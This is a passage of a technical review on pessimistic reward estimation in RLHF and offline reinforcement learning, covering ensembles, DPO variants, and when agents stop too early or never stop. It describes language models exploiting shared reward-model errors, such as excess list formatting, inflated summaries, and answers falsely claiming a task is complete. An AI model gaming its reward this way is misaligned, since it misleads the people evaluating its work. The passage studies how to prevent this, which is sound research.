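In the last row, the Gaussian version falls far below −2, the lowest score any of the ten models gave. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value that low.

They still recommend the Gaussian version as a default, because a small ensemble contains too little information for anything finer. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%, so A's penalty of 1 at β = 0.5 could easily come out as 0.3 or 1.7. At 0.3, A would beat B after all.

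In the derivation, β is also the strength of the language model's KL penalty, which saves the designer from tuning λ. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity and say they need not be. They also show that a Bayesian argument from the same distribution gives μ + σ²/(2β), which *rewards* uncertainty. The reason to be pessimistic is therefore that the language model will search for answers the reward model overrates, not that the mathematics requires it.

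### What the ensemble experiments found

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the rules in an artificial setting devised by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human raters. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers, and five much smaller reward models learned from those labels. Coste and colleagues could then compare the small models' scores with the gold score throughout the language model's training. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

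In best-of-N sampling, both pessimistic rules avoided overoptimisation even at N = 12,500. They gave a final gold score around 30% higher than a single reward model did with clean labels, and around 75% higher with noisy ones. Averaging the reward models' scores worked well with clean labels but led to overoptimisation with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, and performance was noticeably worse. Pessimism was therefore most useful for allowing a weaker KL penalty.

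Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five separate times. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time in both summarisation and dialogue.

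This made ensembles from different pretraining runs the most useful. On a Reddit summarisation task judged by a larger reward model, best-of-N answers chosen with a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% with one whose members did not. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining scores, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

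Much of the benefit credited to pessimistic ensembles may therefore come from averaging out errors. The case for also subtracting a penalty is strongest when labels are noisy or the KL penalty is weak, as in the tests by Coste and colleagues.

Later work has reduced the computing resources ensembles need by having members share parts of a network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one network with three separate output layers, which did about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025), in a review of earlier work, reports that ensembles resist reward hacking better when each member has a small set of extra weights throughout the network than when only the output layer varies. However, the more of a network the members share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

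### Errors that all the reward models share

A penalty on disagreement between reward models cannot detect an error that they all make. If five models each give a worthless answer 3 points, the mean and the lowest score are both 3 and the variance is 0, so none of the rules lowers the score.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors after reinforcement learning with their most diverse ensembles, and found several:

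- A dialogue assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format, whether raters had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long and copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

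In each case the individual reward models encouraged the same habit as the ensemble. For example, raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly amplified that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards such answers.

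Adding reward models to the ensemble will not help if they are all trained on the same wrong comparisons. If graders consistently prefer answers that falsely claim a task is complete, all the reward models will learn to give those answers higher scores.

Another approach is to penalise unusual answers, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model whose internal representation keeps information relevant to preferences and discards the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation, far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Their method subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with this distance, and they prove that doing so is equivalent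 to using a pessimistic objective in that representation.

A distance penalty can catch an error that a whole ensemble shares if the answers that exploit the error look unusual. It also penalises excellent answers that are unusual. The penalty depends on how answers are represented, because an answer that exploits the error but looks ordinary in that representation receives no penalty.

### Choosing among sampled answers

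Yu, Wu and Block apply a similar penalty to best-of-N sampling and call it "caution". They train a small network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for typical answers. The small network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it trained on, so the program chooses the answer with the highest

reward score − λ × (squared prediction error).

They sampled answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model and trained the predictor only on the model's answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512. For "caution alone", the program ignored the reward score and chose the answer with the smallest prediction error.

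| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | **82.6 → 81.1** | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | **13.6 → 11.9** |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | **22.9 → 22.1** |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, although the predictor had never seen problems like those in BigBench-Hard. But on two of the three tests, ignoring the reward model worked best. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favoring the language model's typical answers, which are more often right than its strange ones, rather than from better estimates of reward. If so, caution would help less on problems where the typical answer is wrong.

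The choice of features also mattered. When Yu, Wu and Block had the small network predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0%. They prove that caution improves on ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, under assumptions they describe as somewhat strong.

A more traditional lower bound helped much less. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) trained a reward model on 42,306 comparisons by people in many countries, allowing for differences in the raters' reliability. It then computed a confidence interval for each answer's reward and chose the answer with the highest lower bound. The paper tested four kinds of best-of-N with and without this change, at five values of N, using a separate reward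 model as the judge. The pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of the 20 cases.

The gains were small compared with the damage from overoptimisation. In plain best-of-N, the judge's average score fell from 294.7 at N = 40 to 244.3 at N = 128. With the lower bound, it fell from 299.8 to 249.7, so pessimism added about five points at each size but did not reduce the fall of about fifty points. Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a pretrained language model, and their interval covers only uncertainty about the weights. This is one likely reason the gains were small, because the interval can be narrow and wrong if the features miss something that people care about.

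### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model. The trained model then contains an implied reward for answer a to prompt x:

β · ln( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + a constant that depends only on x

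Here π is the trained model and π_ref is the reference. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference, because the same difference in reward then corresponds to a smaller change in probability.

DPO can overoptimise too, because it treats the implied reward as exact. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) give the example of two answers with nearly equal estimated rewards, where the slightly higher estimate is far less certain. DPO favours the answer with the higher estimate, although the other is the cautious choice.

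The PEPO method splits the preference data into L parts and trains a separate model on each. It then gives each answer the lowest probability any model assigns it, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The example below shows how two models might combine, leaving out a correction that puts them on a common scale.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
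| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator also takes the lowest probability, but it uses the probability left over, which would be 0.30 here, as its chance of asking a human for help. PEPO instead draws answers from one model until it accepts one, which takes longer when the models disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could reply "I do not know" after too many rejections, but they leave this to future work.

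PEPO provably needs preference data to cover only one good policy, while DPO needs the data to cover nearly everything the model might say. χ²PO and DPO+SFT, two earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, have similar guarantees. χ²PO penalizes leaving the reference model more strongly, and DPO+SFT adds training that imitates good answers. Both guarantees require the developer to know how likely each answer in the dataset was under the model that wrote it, or to have a model close enough to that one. Developers often have neither, for example when other companies' models wrote the answers.

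Barla and colleagues tested the methods on a dataset of this kind. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once L was large enough. With a Llama model, the best win rates were 76.1% for PEPO, 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. With a Mistral model, they were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and it requires far more models than the experiments used. Even with ten prompts, ten possible answers and a 10% chance of error, the formula for L gives 33 models, while Barla and colleagues used two or three. Using more models would leave less data for each, which lowered performance in some of their tests. PEPO's models also share a starting point and a group of graders, so splitting the data protects against chance errors in the labels more than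 against a bias shared by all the labels.

### When the worst case rates every answer zero

Pessimism can also fail when the set of possible rewards does contain the true one. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a problem in which every answer is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). A learner sees labelled answers to some prompts, then has to pick a good answer to a new prompt from several candidates, at least one of which is good.

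The pessimistic learner first discards every reward function that contradicts the labels or rates all the new answers bad. It then gives each answer the lowest reward that any remaining function assigns to it. This sometimes works perfectly, for example when the answers are doses of a drug and every dose up to some unknown limit is safe. If the candidates are 20 mg and 40 mg and at least one is safe, then 20 mg must be safe. The learner gives 20 mg a reward of 1 and 40 mg a reward of 0.

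In the counterexample, every prompt has the same two possible answers. Answer 1 is good for every prompt except possibly one, and nobody knows which. For that exceptional prompt, answer 2 is certain to be good instead. A prompt that was not in the training data could be the exception or an ordinary one.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If the prompt is ordinary | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| If the prompt is the exception | 0 or 1 | 1 |
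| Lowest possible reward | **0** | **0** |

The pessimistic learner rates both answers zero, so it has no basis for choosing between them, even though always choosing answer 1 would be wrong for at most one prompt. Because it takes the minimum for each answer separately, it loses the information that the two answers are never both bad. It also ignores how rarely answer 1 is wrong.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a tournament solves this problem. The learner trains on pairs of one good and one bad answer, and learns to tell which is which. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the answer with the most wins. Suppose three candidates are good and two are bad. If the learner judges every mixed pair correctly, each good answer wins at least twice, while a bad answer wins at most once, against the other bad one.

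Real reward models give scores on a continuous scale, so exact ties at the bottom will be rare. But judging each answer by its lowest score in an ensemble loses the same kind of information about how answers compare. The effect of a tie also depends on what the system can do. Cohen and Hutter's agent calls its mentor when its pessimistic value is zero, but a program that must always return an answer needs another rule.

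### Does conservative training make later reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative offline training leads to *more* reward hacking when a language model later trains online. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO at three strengths (β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). They then trained each version further against the mean score of three smaller reward models and checked its true performance on GSM8K problems.

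They measured reward hacking by the gap

(reward score ÷ size of its starting value) − (true accuracy ÷ its starting value)

and added up the positive part of this gap over the whole of online training. The total damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. Their explanation is that a high β narrows the range of answers the model gives, which leaves it in a region where the reward models are uncertain and easy to exploit.

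"Conservative" here means staying close to a reference model. During online training, the language model maximised the mean of the three reward scores, with no penalty when the scores disagreed. Despite its title, the experiment therefore provides little evidence about pessimistic rewards, but it could still reveal a danger in relying on closeness to a reference model.

The evidence for that danger is weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three conditions and report no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation they report cannot reach the p < 0.05 they give for it. They also derive a recommended limit for β of 1.082 by fitting a three-parameter curve to the three results, though they acknowledge that such a curve must pass through all three points.

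The evidence doesn't support the proposed mechanism either. After DPO, the three models had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are), at 0.81 to 0.82. During online training, the most conservative model's outputs became slightly more varied rather than less. The main text states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in the appendix arrives at the opposite result. The proof also omits a term for the reference model's own probabilities, so it doesn't establish either direction in general. The high-β model's answers were closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers were, yet the paper concludes that conservative training pushes answers away from that data.

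Sahoo and colleagues also used the same β to set the strength of the KL penalty during online training. The model with the most conservative offline training therefore had the strongest KL penalty online, so the results cannot show which of the two made the difference.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the gap as negative throughout online training, but their measure of damage adds up only positive gaps, so it would then be zero. The totals they report must come from moments when the gap was above zero, which their description leaves out. They also interpret a negative gap as a sign that the reward score overstates true performance, but by their formula it means that accuracy grew more than the score did, relative to where each began.

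At the lowest β, the gap reached about −3,000,000, which suggests division by a number close to zero. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that got no problems right in its first check and 36% right in a later one would have a gap of about −3,000,000. The differences in "damage" could then come more from the starting values than from reward hacking.

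The reward models disagreed more about the answers of the more conservative models, which is still a reason for further work. The average spread was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, from the least to the most conservative model. The trend is small and covers only three models, but it goes against the assumption that reward models will find it easier to judge a model trained to stay near its reference. The general warning is also reasonable, because staying close to a reference during offline training doesn't guarantee how the model will behave once it starts optimising a different reward. A proper test would keep the online KL penalty the same for every model, repeat each run several times, and report the reward scores and accuracies themselves.

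## When does a pessimistic agent stop too early, and when does it never stop?

An agent that works in steps has to decide when to finish, whether by handing over a parcel, sending an answer or calling "finish". Pessimism can lower the estimated value of both stopping and continuing. Which falls further depends on what the log contains and what value the designer assigns to ending.

### The rule for stopping

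Suppose the warehouse robot has to fetch one particular parcel. It earns 1 for handing over the right one and 0 for the wrong one, and handing over a parcel ends the task, so it is a stop action. The robot can hand over its best guess now or check more shelves first. If it subtracts a penalty at every step, as in pessimistic value iteration, it carries on only if

value of carrying on − penalties for the further steps and the eventual ending > value of stopping now − penalty for stopping now.

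Rearranged, this becomes

gain from carrying on > penalties for carrying on − penalty for stopping now.

With no penalties, the robot carries on whenever the gain is above zero. Pessimism raises that threshold when the log has little data about carrying on, and lowers it, possibly below zero, when the log has little data about stopping.

The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate both cases. The penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The log's averages are exactly right, so any mistake the robot makes comes from the penalties.

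| Log | Choice | True value | Records | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stop now | 0.60 | 400 | 0.05 | **0.55** |
| First | Three more shelves, then hand over | **0.90** | 64 per shelf, 100 for the handover | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Second | Stop now | 0.60 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second | Three more shelves, then an automatic end | 0.60 | 400 per shelf | 0.15 | **0.45** |

With the first log, the robot commits early and misses a true gain of 0.30, because it would search further only if the gain exceeded 0.475 − 0.05 = 0.425. This mistake is consistent with the theorem of Jin and colleagues, which limits the loss to twice the penalties on the better path, or 0.95.

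With more than 144 records for each shelf, the robot would carry on. But each step in a plan adds a penalty that shrinks only with the square root of the number of records of that step, so a plan with five times as many steps needs about 25 times as many records of each step.

Adding the penalties is also harsh, because it assumes every estimate is too high by its full margin at once. If the four errors were independent, a more natural total would be the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.24. Carrying on would then score 0.66, and the robot would check the shelves. Some early stopping therefore comes from how an algorithm combines its penalties, even when the log is reasonably good.

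With the second log, the robot checks three shelves without improving its guess. A time limit then ends the task, and the system hands over whatever the robot is holding. The example doesn't penalize this automatic ending because it needs no stop action. The log contains hundreds of extra checks but only four early handovers. If each check reduced the reward by 0.05, carrying on would still score 0.30 against 0.10 for stopping, and the robot would lose 0.15 over the three checks. If the log had 45 records of stopping instead of four, the robot would stop.

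An agent keeps going for a long time only if the penalty on each step is very small. If the automatic end were 20 steps away instead of three, the penalties on the second log would add up to 1.0, and the robot would stop at once. With 10,000 records of each step, the penalties would add up to only 0.2, and the robot would use all 20 steps. An agent is therefore most likely to keep going when its log has thousands of records of the routine steps but only a few of the decision to stop.

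### An agent that read everything

In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) trained agents to look up health insurers' rules, including one that never chose to stop. American insurers require prior authorisation for some procedures, meaning they must agree that a procedure is medically necessary before paying for it. At each step, the agent either retrieves one of the ten unread passages that best match a request or stops, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. A rule-based program then approves the request, denies it or leaves it pending, using only the retrieved passages. The agent earns +1 if this decision matches the one the program reaches with all 186 passages, and −1 otherwise. Each retrieval reduces the reward by 0.1.

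The log held 2,000 episodes produced by simple policies. Some policies always retrieved three or five passages, one followed a heuristic, and two acted partly at random. CQL lowers the values of actions that are rare in the log, and IQL learns only from actions in it. Sharifullin and colleagues also adapted DPO, a preference method for language models, to compare actions taken at the same step of better and worse episodes. They tested each trained agent on 200 new requests.

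| Policy | Correct decisions | Steps | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| CQL | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 10.6 | −0.12 |
| IQL | 62.5% | 3.4 | **+0.01** |
| Always five passages | 62.0% | 6.0 | −0.26 |
| Always three passages | 54.0% | 4.0 | −0.22 |
| Heuristic | 51.0% | 3.4 | −0.22 |

CQL used all 20 steps on every request. The totals are consistent with a 0.1 penalty for every step except the last, which makes CQL's score 0.92 − 0.08 − 19 × 0.1 = −1.06. An agent that stopped immediately and was always wrong would have scored slightly better, at −1. DPO matched CQL's accuracy on every procedure in about half the steps, so CQL's extra reading did not improve its accuracy.

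If accuracy is what matters, IQL made the opposite mistake and stopped too early. Its accuracy was only 10%, 33% and 16% on the three hardest procedures, all of them scans, where CQL and DPO reached 75%, 60% and 74%. Many passages about these scans also match requests for other procedures, so the useful ones are harder to find. But IQL scored best on the reward that Sharifullin and colleagues had set. Compared with IQL, CQL gains 0.59 in reward from more correct decisions but loses 1.66 from its extra steps. When the researchers retrained IQL with a step penalty of 0.05, it took 9.0 steps and reached 82% accuracy. Its early stopping was mainly a response to the original step penalty, so it is not evidence that pessimism makes agents stop early.

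### Did pessimism keep it from stopping?

Sharifullin and colleagues attribute CQL's behaviour to its penalty. The agent stops only once per episode but retrieves several times, so they think CQL treats stopping as an unfamiliar action and suppresses it. This resembles the second worked example, but the explanation doesn't fit the log well. If each of the 2,000 episodes ended with one stop, stopping would make up about 24% of the 8,352 logged steps, compared with about 9% for an average action among the eleven available.

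Behaviour cloning gives a better clue, because it has no values or penalties and it never stopped either. The extra term in this version of CQL is, for each logged step,

ln( sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions a ) − Q(s, logged action).

CQL's pessimism term equals −ln of the probability that a policy choosing actions in proportion to e^Q would assign to the logged action. Behaviour cloning minimises the same quantity. With the default strength of 1, CQL was mostly imitating the log, because this term made up 2.38 of its total training loss of 2.62 at the start and 1.21 of 1.71 at the end. The error in fitting the actual rewards rose from 0.24 to 0.49 over the same period.

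Imitation could easily produce an agent that never stops. The agent sees the request and an average of the passages it has read, but not how many it has read, so it can't easily tell the third passage from the fifth. If the logged policies mostly took the best-matching passage, that action would be more common than stopping in nearly every state, and an agent that always takes the most likely action would keep retrieving until it reached the limit. Sharifullin and colleagues conclude that CQL reinforced exhaustive retrieval already present in the data. But the logged episodes lasted only three to eight steps, so the logged policies often retrieved another passage, and the agents kept doing so for far longer than any logged episode.

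CQL used all 20 steps at step costs of 0.05 and 0.1. Raising the cost to 0.2 reduced this to 14.9 steps, with 91.5% accuracy. Reading everything was already a poor choice at 0.05, where IQL's nine steps would earn about 0.24 and CQL's twenty about −0.11. This contradicts Sharifullin and colleagues' explanation that the lower costs were too small to outweigh the benefit of reading everything. At 0.2, CQL would still earn about −1.95, so a higher cost can make an agent like this stop sooner without making it stop at a sensible time.

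The task was also simplified. The requests were synthetic, a program with fixed rules judged the answers, and the logged policies were crude. Sharifullin and colleagues acknowledge all three limits. The study shows that an offline agent can fail to stop even when each further step lowers its net reward. It doesn't separate the effect of penalizing thin evidence from that of simply imitating the log, because CQL's correction depends on an action's share of the log, not its number of records.

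### What an ending is worth

Besides the records, the value assigned after termination can tilt the decision. By convention it is zero, but Kobayashi (2023) points out in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* that zero is neutral only if the rewards average zero. For example, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, continuing forever is worth 100, so any ending looks worse than continuing. If the reward is −1 instead, continuing is worth −100, and any ending looks better, even a failure.

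Sometimes the designer wants that, but it is a problem when nobody chose the sign of the reward deliberately. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best in a task of fixed length, but it can when the agent is able to end the task.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of tests for this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in EarlyTerm+ and −1 per step in EarlyTerm−. A good agent should keep the episode going in EarlyTerm+ and end it in EarlyTerm−.

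The tests covered three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Two implementations prolonged every episode, so they matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third ended episodes early, so it succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. Anyone who tried only one of the two tasks could have mistaken a bias toward long or short episodes for skill.

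The direction of the bias depends on how the program turns the discriminator's output D, the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, into a reward. The formula −ln(1 − D) is never negative, while ln(D) is never positive. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) work out how strong the first bias can be. Suppose the agent earns R for each step the expert would take and 0 for any other. Just before the goal, it can

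- take the last expert step, earn R and finish, or
- alternate between a wrong step and a right one forever, which is worth R · γ/(1 − γ²).

The loop is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618, and almost 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

Negative rewards instead encourage the agent to end the episode early, which can look like success. Jena and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5, so that it gave no information about the expert. The negative formula then gave the agent a reward of about −0.69 at every step. In simple tasks where only reaching the goal ended the episode, the agent still learned to reach it. In tasks with several endings, agents trained with negative rewards learned poor policies. One such task ended when the agent opened any of four doors, although only the red door counted as success.

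*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the state after the ending instead of assuming it is zero. Jena and colleagues object that this can treat all endings alike, so the agent may still not tell success from failure. They propose the reward ln(D) − ln(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. The agent then gains no net reward by looping, and if it exits early, it misses the reward for the last correct step. In their tests, this reward did better than the existing methods on tasks with several endings.

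### How penalties turn an ending into an escape

A pessimistic penalty acts like a negative reward at every uncertain step. Suppose a task has a true reward of 0.05 per step and the penalty is 0.08, so the agent receives −0.03 per step. With γ = 0.99, continuing indefinitely has a true value of 5, but the agent values it at −3. If the log covers endings well, the agent values ending at 0, so it ends a task that was worth continuing.

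MOPO's penalty discourages an agent from trying something new, but it can also make the reward negative at every step, which encourages the agent to end the episode early. Pessimistic value iteration limits this effect by raising any negative score to zero, so continuing never scores lower than an ending worth zero.

Lowering the value of endings as well might seem to restore the balance. Kobayashi does this for agents that learn online, by using the target

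r + γ · V(s′) − Ũ

at a termination. The correction Ũ is never negative, and it shrinks as the agent's situation becomes steady. An ending is therefore never worth more than carrying on from the same place would be.

Kobayashi tested the idea by shifting the rewards to make them always positive or always negative. One task was to keep a double pendulum upright, and the scores below come from one of the two learning algorithms tested.

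| Value after an ending | Rewards always positive | Rewards always negative |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8,662 | 36 |
| Same as carrying on | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately low | **9,358** | **8,132** |

When rewards were negative and the value after the episode ended was set to zero, the agent failed almost completely, as one would expect if letting the pendulum fall was the quickest way to stop the negative rewards. Lowering the value assigned to the ending recovered most of the lost performance. But this method sometimes did slightly worse than the alternatives on a task where an arm reaches for a target, and it gave no consistent advantage when rewards were rare.

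Kobayashi argues for erring on the low side when valuing endings, because an agent that overrates a failed ending will keep failing, while one that underrates a successful ending will keep looking for something better. This is reasonable for a robot that keeps learning by trial and error. But an offline agent with a stop action gets no new experience during training to correct the low estimate, so underrating a successful ending can leave it running indefinitely.

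### When the unknown looks like a way out

The value of an ending matters most for algorithms that use an artificial ending to mark the limits of what they have learned, as MOReL does with its HALT state. Kidambi and colleagues made HALT as bad as the worst possible future in their proofs, but in their experiments they used a single penalty, sometimes only 30 below the lowest reward in the data.

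That penalty could be too small in a task where every step has a negative reward. Suppose each step gives −1, γ is 0.99, and the robot needs 60 more steps to finish, with no bonus at the end. The remaining discounted rewards add up to about −45. If the lowest reward in the data is −1 and the penalty is 30 below it, halting gives −31, so the robot does better in its model by taking an unknown step. This happens whenever 37 or more steps remain. A penalty of 100 or more would prevent it, since the discounted step rewards can never add up to less than −100.

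The mechanism meant to keep the robot away from the unknown instead sends it into an unfamiliar aisle to end its penalties. The real warehouse has no HALT state, so the penalties continue there.

The recent method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* has a version of this weakness. It gives an unknown step its immediate reward and a future value of zero, which is pessimistic if future rewards are positive but the best available value if they are negative. The method also subtracts a penalty when its models disagree about the future value, but it measures the disagreement after setting the value to zero for each model that flags the step as unknown. If all the models flag the step, their values are identical and the penalty disappears. The paper's benchmark tasks reward robots for moving forward, so this problem was unlikely to appear.

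### Time limits recorded as endings

A time limit can accidentally introduce a false zero when a truncation is recorded as a termination. This makes a good position look worthless, as with the robot cut off near the dock, but it can also make a bad position look better than it is. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.01, delivery gives a reward of 1, and the recording stops when the robot is lost, 150 steps from the dock. Ignoring discounting, continuing is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the cutoff is recorded as a termination, the agent learns a value of 0 instead.

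Such cuts are common, and the Gymnasium library, described by Towers and colleagues, applies a time limit to its environments by default. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking and running, reports significant improvements when the learning target continues past the limit. The improvements are especially large for a four-legged robot and the half-cheetah, which reach the limit more easily. The paper also notes that researchers often overlook this choice or do not document it.

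Pardo and colleagues extend the advice to every interruption that the environment did not cause. For example, a record may end because an operator switches off the robot, the program crashes or the computing budget runs out, even though the task could have continued. Labelling these interruptions correctly matters more when the agent is pessimistic. If one is recorded as a true ending, the agent compares a value of zero, well supported by data, with a heavily penalised estimate of the value of continuing.

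### Deleting the falls

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows how much can depend on a single label. Li, Misra and colleagues deleted every recorded fall of the hopper and the walker before training agents on wrong rewards.

They did this because a termination is, in effect, a state the agent can stay in forever. If a fall is recorded as a termination, the fallen state is part of the data support, so a robot can stay within the data by falling over. With the falls deleted, the data ends just before the robot falls, and a pessimistic agent treats what follows as unknown. The value estimates in their main algorithm, ATAC, could then go down to −200 or lower, whereas a recorded fall would have fixed the value of what follows at 0.

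In the robot-arm tasks, the researchers used the same mechanism in reverse by marking success as a lasting end state. In both cases, they used their knowledge of the task's purpose to decide which endings would count as safe.

Deleting the falls in the wrong-reward runs changed both the rewards and the endings, so Li, Misra and colleagues ran a separate test with the true rewards, where only the endings changed. The table shows the results on the hopper data collected from many different policies. An expert scores about 100, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

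| Algorithm | Score, falls kept | Score, falls deleted | Steps upright, falls kept | Steps upright, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CQL | 79.7 | **4.4** | 802 | 116 |
| IQL | 61.0 | **6.1** | 599 | 101 |

ATAC and PSPI, the two algorithms covered by the theory, barely changed. CQL and IQL collapsed even though every reward was correct. Li, Misra and colleagues suggest that training became unstable without any terminations. This is plausible because bootstrapping estimates each value from the next one, and the next value is known exactly only at a termination. They did not test this explanation further.

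A hopper robot trained with ATAC on recordings of random movement stayed up for 567 steps on average when the falls were deleted from the data, compared with 79 when they were included. The reward was the same in both cases, so the longer survival came from treating a fall as unknown instead of as an ordinary ending with nothing after it. The result varied a lot between runs, and the robot still hardly moved forward.

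Removing every "finish" action from an agent's log would be a poor general rule, because a strongly pessimistic agent would then treat finishing as unknown and might never do it. But keeping them all, including those where the agent gave up or was wrong, would make finishing look safe whether or not the task was done. The log therefore has to show which endings were good outcomes.

### Evidence from language-model agents

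Nobody appears to have tested directly how pessimistic values affect when a language-model agent stops. The prior-authorisation study comes closest, but its agents were small networks with about 265,000 parameters that read numerical summaries of text and generated no text. Work on stopping in language models has so far addressed related problems.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents stop only after many unnecessary interactions, and warns that later actions can reinforce an early mistake. It trains a program to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt at a coding task. This prediction is a learned value, so a designer could subtract a penalty where it is uncertain. The agent would then have the same problem as the warehouse robot, because its choice between stopping and continuing would depend on how well the data cover both options.

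In one kind of stopping problem, thin evidence hardly arises. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a small add-on to decide when a model has reasoned enough to choose its next action. The model's reasoning is already on record, and each checkpoint t has a label y that shows how good the action would be if the model stopped there. The expected score is

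the sum, over all checkpoints t, of (probability of first stopping at t) × γ^t × y.

Suppose the labels at three checkpoints are 0, 1 and 1, and γ is 0.9. An add-on that stops at them with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 scores 0.36 + 0.324 = 0.684. One that always stops at the second scores 0.9. Training can compute these scores exactly because waiting only reveals more of a text that already exists. But when an agent opens files or sends messages, each further step changes its environment, and a log of an attempt that stopped early doesn't record what would have followed.

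Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, cut off reasoning attempts during training when they appear to be failing. They then deliberately treat the cut as a lasting failure, with a reward of its own. On three sets of maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did slightly better than one trained with the standard method:

| Test | Standard training | With early cuts |
|---|---|---|
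| AIME 2024 | 45.25% | 46.28% |
| AMC 2023 | 82.94% | 85.83% |
| MATH-500 | 85.43% | 87.42% |

The cuts also reduced the text generated during training by more than 20%. Recording a cut as an ending works here because the program, unlike a time limit, cuts an attempt for a reason related to its outcome. If the program misjudged a slow but sound attempt, the same rule would teach the model to avoid it. The method doesn't penalize uncertainty, so these results provide little evidence about pessimism itself.

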